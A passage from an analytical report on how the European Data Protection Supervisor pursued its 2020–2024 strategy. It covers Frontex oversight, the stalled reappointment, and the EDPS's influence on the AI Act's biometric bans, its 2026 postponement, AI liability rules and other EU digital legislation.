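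Part of the delay may come from the law. The EDPS complained that vague or overcomplicated wording in Frontex's legal framework left room for different interpretations of the agency's tasks, especially when it collects data to identify suspects.

The EDPS got further with Frontex's transfers of personal data to Europol. In January 2025 it reprimanded Frontex for breaching the regulation that governs it when it sent Europol data about people suspected of cross-border crime. Frontex has since adopted specific rules on collecting and sharing such data. Partly for this reason, the EDPS closed its audit follow-up in November 2025, though Frontex had yet to finish some security measures. For people interviewed after being stopped at a border, a change in what officers may pass to the police probably matters more than a finding about cloud software.

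The EDPS also struggled to be consulted on new border systems. The Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, records biometric data of non-EU nationals on short stays. The Commission did not consult data protection authorities when preparing the system's public information campaign, although the law required it to. The EDPS and national authorities commented anyway, asking for clearer explanations of what data the system collects, why it collects them, and what the consequences are for travellers.

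### Sustainability

The promise on sustainability produced few visible results. SCL's *EDPS strategy to 2024 will focus on digital solidarity* summarises the environmental argument that AI, blockchain and illegal tracking were adding to carbon emissions, and short-lived connected devices to dangerous waste. The EDPS called this a great source of concern. But none of its nine performance indicators measures energy, emissions or waste, and none of the twelve chapters in its review of the mandate is about sustainability.

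Ordinary enforcement may have helped sustainability a little if, as the strategy argued, holding less data saves energy and reduces waste. By that reasoning, the Europol order would also have had an environmental benefit if it had taken effect. Without figures, nobody can tell whether the savings were meaningful, and sustainability looks more like an argument for data protection than a programme of work.

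### The disputed reappointment

Wiewiórowski's five-year term ended in December 2024 with no successor in place. The Parliament and the Council appoint the Supervisor jointly, but they disagreed on whom to choose. In January 2025 the Parliament's civil liberties committee voted on four candidates. Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official who specialised in data protection, came first with 32 votes, and the others received 30, 26 and 11, while the Council backed Wiewiórowski.

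Some committee members may well have voted on Wiewiórowski's record and wanted a change of direction, but others may simply have preferred Gencarelli's experience of negotiating international data rules. Gencarelli gained that experience at the Commission, which was a drawback because the Commission attracts more admissible complaints to the EDPS than any other institution. Governments may have wanted to keep Wiewiórowski for continuity and for his independence from the Commission. National interests may also have played a part, since he is Polish and Poland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time. Resentment over the Europol lawsuit does little to explain why the Parliament and the Council preferred different candidates, because both were defendants.

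The committee's vote is poor evidence of whether the 2020 strategy had worked. Its members were choosing a person for the next five years, the ballots did not record their reasons, and only two votes separated the top two candidates.

The deadlock lasted through 2025. On 3 December 2026, the EDPS website still listed Wiewiórowski as Supervisor under his 2019 appointment, almost two years after his term ended. Under EU law, a Supervisor stays in office until replaced. Without a new mandate, the EDPS continued to follow the 2020–2024 strategy in its work in 2025.

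## Influencing EU digital legislation

The EDPS can order an EU institution to change its practices, but it can only advise EU lawmakers. Much of the strategy depended on that advice, because a halt to facial recognition or new liability rules for AI would need legislation.

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to produce the result it wants. The EDPS never used the phrase in the strategy, but its commitments on legislation imply one. Reconstructed from them, the theory has four premises:

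1. The Commission consults the EDPS early, while a text can still change.
2. The EDPS's expertise persuades the people who draft and amend the law.
3. Lawmakers put the advice into the final text.
4. The resulting rule lasts.

### The advisory instruments

The EDPS's non-binding advisory instruments differ mainly in their timing and in who supports them. Informal comments probably offer the best chance of changing a text, because the Commission is not yet committed to it. An Article 42 opinion comes up to eight weeks after the request, when the Commission has usually published its proposal and begun to defend it. By then the advice is most useful to the Parliament and the Council, which can amend the proposal. A joint opinion also has the support of the national data protection authorities.

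The EDPS can also comment publicly. In the strategy, it promised to warn people about any use of technology that violated the "essence" of their fundamental rights, the core that no law may take away, however good its purpose. It published remarks on spyware in 2022 and issued guidance for lawmakers on drafting laws that involve personal data in 2024.

Lawmakers have reasons to listen to even unwelcome advice. *Data protection watchdogs call for a ban on automated facial recognition*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the authorities offering the advice also enforce data protection law. In addition, the Court of Justice can strike down a law that violates fundamental rights, as it did in 2014 with the directive on retaining phone and internet records.

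### From a moratorium to Article 5 of the AI Act

The request for a moratorium on automated recognition is the best test of the theory, because the EDPS made it early, repeated it often and later claimed success.

The Commission consulted the EDPS on a draft of its White Paper on AI on 29 January 2020, three weeks before publication. The EDPS provided informal comments, then issued a public opinion on 29 June, the day before the strategy appeared (EDPS, 2020). The opinion and the strategy both supported a temporary halt to the automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals.

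The EDPS gave two main reasons in the opinion. First, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, is easy to hide and doesn't need their cooperation. Second, once the cameras and software are in place, their owners can find new uses for them. During the pandemic, some people had already suggested using such systems to check whether the public wore masks and kept their distance.

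In the strategy, the EDPS wanted the halt to allow time for "an informed and democratic debate". In the opinion, it added that the halt should continue until the EU and its member states had all the appropriate safeguards, including a legal framework to ensure that each use was proportionate.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal banned police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions, but did not include the moratorium the EDPS had called for. GRC World Forums reported that the EDPS said it "regrets" that the Commission had not addressed its calls.

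Two months later, the request became much broader. In EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), the two bodies called for "a general ban on any use of AI" to recognise faces, voices or other human features automatically in places open to the public, whatever the purpose. They no longer wanted a pause, and they attacked the logic of the proposal's limits:

- **Live and later identification.** The proposal restricted only live systems. But if police can identify everyone at a protest from recordings a week later, people may be just as afraid to attend.
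- **Police and private use.** A private security firm that identifies passers-by threatens the same rights as a police force.
- **Exceptions for serious crime.** There will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify leaving the system on, and it must scan everybody to find them.

The first two arguments are strong, because the harm to a passer-by depends little on when the search happens or who runs it. The third is more debatable. A court can limit a search to one place, one period and one suspect, which is very different from leaving the cameras on permanently. Such limits reduce the number of people scanned, but everyone who walks past during the search still has their face checked.

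The Parliament largely accepted the case against live identification and voted in June 2023 to ban it in public spaces for everyone. National governments wanted exceptions for the police. In the final text, Article 5 forbids live remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, except where it is strictly necessary to

- search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
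- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
- locate or identify a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes.

A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them, so the ban is complete everywhere else.

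Article 5 of the AI Act does not ban identifying people from recorded footage. The Act treats this as a high-risk use, for which the police generally need approval. Article 5 also does not stop a shop or stadium from identifying visitors, which the GDPR still regulates.

In its mandate review, the EDPS wrote that it and the EDPB had "successfully called for a ban on the general use of automated recognition". In 2021 they had called for a "general ban on any use", which left no room for the exceptions that the later wording allows. Even the later wording overstates the result, which was only a partial ban, because Article 5 covers only live identification by one kind of user.

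The EDPS and the EDPB had more success with some of their other requests. The table compares the main ones with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Request in the joint opinion | Final AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all automated recognition of people in public spaces | Bans live identification by police, with exceptions | Small part adopted |
| Ban large-scale remote identification online | Bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Partly adopted |
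| Ban social scoring by companies as well as authorities | Covers both, but only where the score leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment | Largely adopted |
| Ban the use of biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, politics, sexual orientation and similar traits | Bans inferring race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but not gender | Partly adopted |
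| Ban emotion recognition, except for uses such as health and research | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly adopted |
| Ban police predictions of whether a person will offend | Bans them if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly adopted |
| Require outside checks on high-risk AI before it goes on the market | Lets most developers of stand-alone systems check their own | Mostly rejected |
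| State that data protection law applies to AI | Does so in Article 2(7) | Adopted |

The last request matters because it gives data protection authorities a clear basis for acting against an AI system even if it satisfies the AI Act. The 2026 amendments kept the provision, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### The same AI rules for EU institutions

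The EDPS was more successful in recommending that any new AI law apply to EU institutions as well as member states, a simpler request that it made in both the White Paper opinion and the strategy. The Commission included the institutions in its 2021 proposal. The EDPB and EDPS "strongly" welcomed their inclusion, and lawmakers kept it.

The proposal also made the EDPS the market surveillance authority for the institutions' AI systems. It can investigate complaints about them and fine institutions that break the rules. For certain high-risk systems it is also the "notified body", which checks that a system meets the requirements before an institution uses it. The EDPS may therefore have to investigate a system it had approved, which could make it reluctant to find fault.

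The EDPS welcomed the role, but in the 2021 joint opinion, it and the EDPB asked whether the EDPS would have all the duties and powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority. They noted that market surveillance law was written for physical products and includes tasks such as laboratory checks on samples. They also warned that the new work would need far more money and staff, and could otherwise interfere with data protection supervision.

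EU institutions face lower maximum fines than companies for prohibited uses of AI, even though the rules are equal. The EDPS can fine an institution up to €1.5 million, while a company risks up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The gap is less unfair than it looks, because fines on EU institutions come out of public money, and member states may decide how far to fine their own public authorities.

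The Act also allows more time for AI in the EU's large border and police databases. The EDPS and the EDPB had objected to the original proposal, which exempted systems already in use unless their design or purpose changed significantly. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components that were in these databases before August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030. This was an improvement on the proposal, but migrants, whose data fill many of the databases, may have to wait years for protection. National authorities have until August 2030 to bring their existing high-risk systems into compliance.

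In 2025 the EDPS surveyed the institutions' use of high-risk AI. Schröter (2026) reports in *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor* that Wiewiórowski said the institutions tended not to build their own tools and relied increasingly on generative AI and products already on the market. The EDPS will therefore often supervise institutions that did not design the systems they use and may not know how they work. It faced the same problem of dependence on suppliers with Microsoft 365.

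### The postponement of 2026

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in late 2025. The EDPS and the EDPB responded with a joint opinion, posted on 21 January 2026 according to *EU AI Act Conformity Key For Cos. Despite Enforcement Delay* (Judge-Raza and Leong, 2026). The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May.

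The final law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It moved two dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and policing, must comply from 2 December 2027.
- High-risk AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

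A practical reason for the delay was that the official technical standards were not ready. Developers who follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. Without them, developers would have had to guess what many of the requirements meant in practice. According to the updated version of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Wiewiórowski said that he could not "be happy about the postponement" but accepted that some changes were necessary.

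The postponement is a mixed result for the theory's fourth premise, that rules last. Lawmakers did not weaken the prohibitions in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025. They added new ones, applicable from 2 December 2026, against using AI to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. But they delayed the AI Act's specific limits on identifying people from recorded footage by 16 months. The EDPS had wanted to ban this practice, but lawmakers chose to regulate it instead.

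The high-risk rules remain law but will apply later than planned. This is a much milder outcome than in the Europol case, where lawmakers overrode an EDPS order within six months.

### Liability for damage caused by AI

In the strategy, the EDPS called for "strict liability rules" for AI. Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EDPS wanted both manufacturers and controllers (the organisations that decide how to use personal data) to be liable, even if the defect resulted from a decision the system made by itself after it was sold.

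The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies much of this to manufacturers. It treats software, including AI, as a product. When deciding whether a system is defective, a court must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If the technology's complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the victim to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, which the manufacturer must then disprove.

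But the directive leaves out the harms that matter most to a data protection authority. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal files. Discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability, so a job applicant whom a recruitment system rejects because of her ethnicity must rely on data protection or discrimination law instead. The directive also applies mainly to those who make or supply a product, so an organisation that only uses AI is generally outside its scope.

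The separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Liability would still have depended on fault, so the proposal was weaker than what the EDPS sought in the strategy. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

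The EDPS therefore got the strict liability rules it wanted for manufacturers, but not for organisations that use AI. The new product rules cover only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it is too early to know how much they will help.

### Privacy of communications, political advertising and child abuse material

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation in 2017 to replace a 2002 directive on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which also covers cookies. In the strategy, the EDPS called for the regulation's adoption, provided it did not weaken existing protections. The Parliament and the Council never agreed on it, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, along with the AI Liability Directive. The 2002 directive and its protections remain in force. The Commission has since proposed moving some of the cookie rules into the GDPR as part of a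 wider package, on which the EDPS and the EDPB issued a joint opinion in February 2026.

The EDPS got more of what it wanted on political advertising, though perhaps not through its own influence. In January 2022 it recommended a full ban on political microtargeting, which means aiming messages at individuals or small groups based on what their online behaviour reveals. The regulation adopted in 2024 allows online targeting only with personal data that people have provided themselves, and only if they explicitly consent to its use for political advertising. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as religion or health. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their EU services in 2025. This brought the largest platforms closer to what the EDPS had requested than the law did, but it also stopped political advertisements that involved no microtargeting.

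The EDPS mainly tried to prevent a proposed law on child sexual abuse material. In May 2022, the Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect abusive images and attempts to groom children. The EDPS supported the aim but considered the method ineffective and dangerous, because offenders could easily avoid detection and innocent people could be wrongly flagged. Providers could not scan for this content without weakening end-to-end encryption, which ensures that only the sender and the recipient can read a message.

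The Parliament and the Council had not agreed on the law by the end of 2024. The Parliament had rejected indiscriminate scanning in 2023, and in November 2025 governments settled on a position without compulsory scanning. Temporary rules meanwhile let providers scan voluntarily. In early 2026 the EDPS said that any extension must "prevent indiscriminate scanning". The EDPS has so far avoided the outcome it feared most, but it was one of many opponents, including cryptographers, messaging companies and several governments.

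### How much credit the EDPS deserves

A match between the EDPS's advice and the final law does not prove that the advice shaped the law. For example, the EDPS was not alone in seeking a ban on facial recognition. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, also demanded a ban on biometric mass surveillance, as described in Biometric Update's *EU civil society group calls for ban on public surveillance biometrics*. The Commission had considered a temporary ban in a draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020. The national authorities co-wrote the 2021 joint opinion through the EDPB, and the Parliament, which had the power to amend the law, wanted a stricter ban than the one it finally accepted. Article 5 might have looked much the same without the EDPS's advice.

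The EDPS has a stronger claim to credit for bringing the EU institutions under the AI Act. It asked for this before the Commission had drafted the law, and few campaigners had reason to prioritise it. But the EU might have done this anyway, since it had already adopted a counterpart to the GDPR for its institutions.

In February 2021 the EDPS also called for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, to include a clear legal basis for cooperation between data protection, consumer and competition authorities. The final Act created a high-level group of regulators that includes the EDPS and the EDPB.

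The EDPS was generally most successful when it asked for changes that imposed little on governments, such as wider scope or better coordination, and least successful when it tried to take a tool away from the police. This suggests that its expertise helped settle questions on which lawmakers had no firm view but rarely overcame a strong political interest.

Comparing the Commission's drafts from before and after it received the EDPS's informal comments would provide better evidence, showing which sentences changed and whether the EDPS had asked for the changes. But the comments are usually unpublished, so outsiders find it hardest to check the EDPS's influence at the stage where it is probably greatest.
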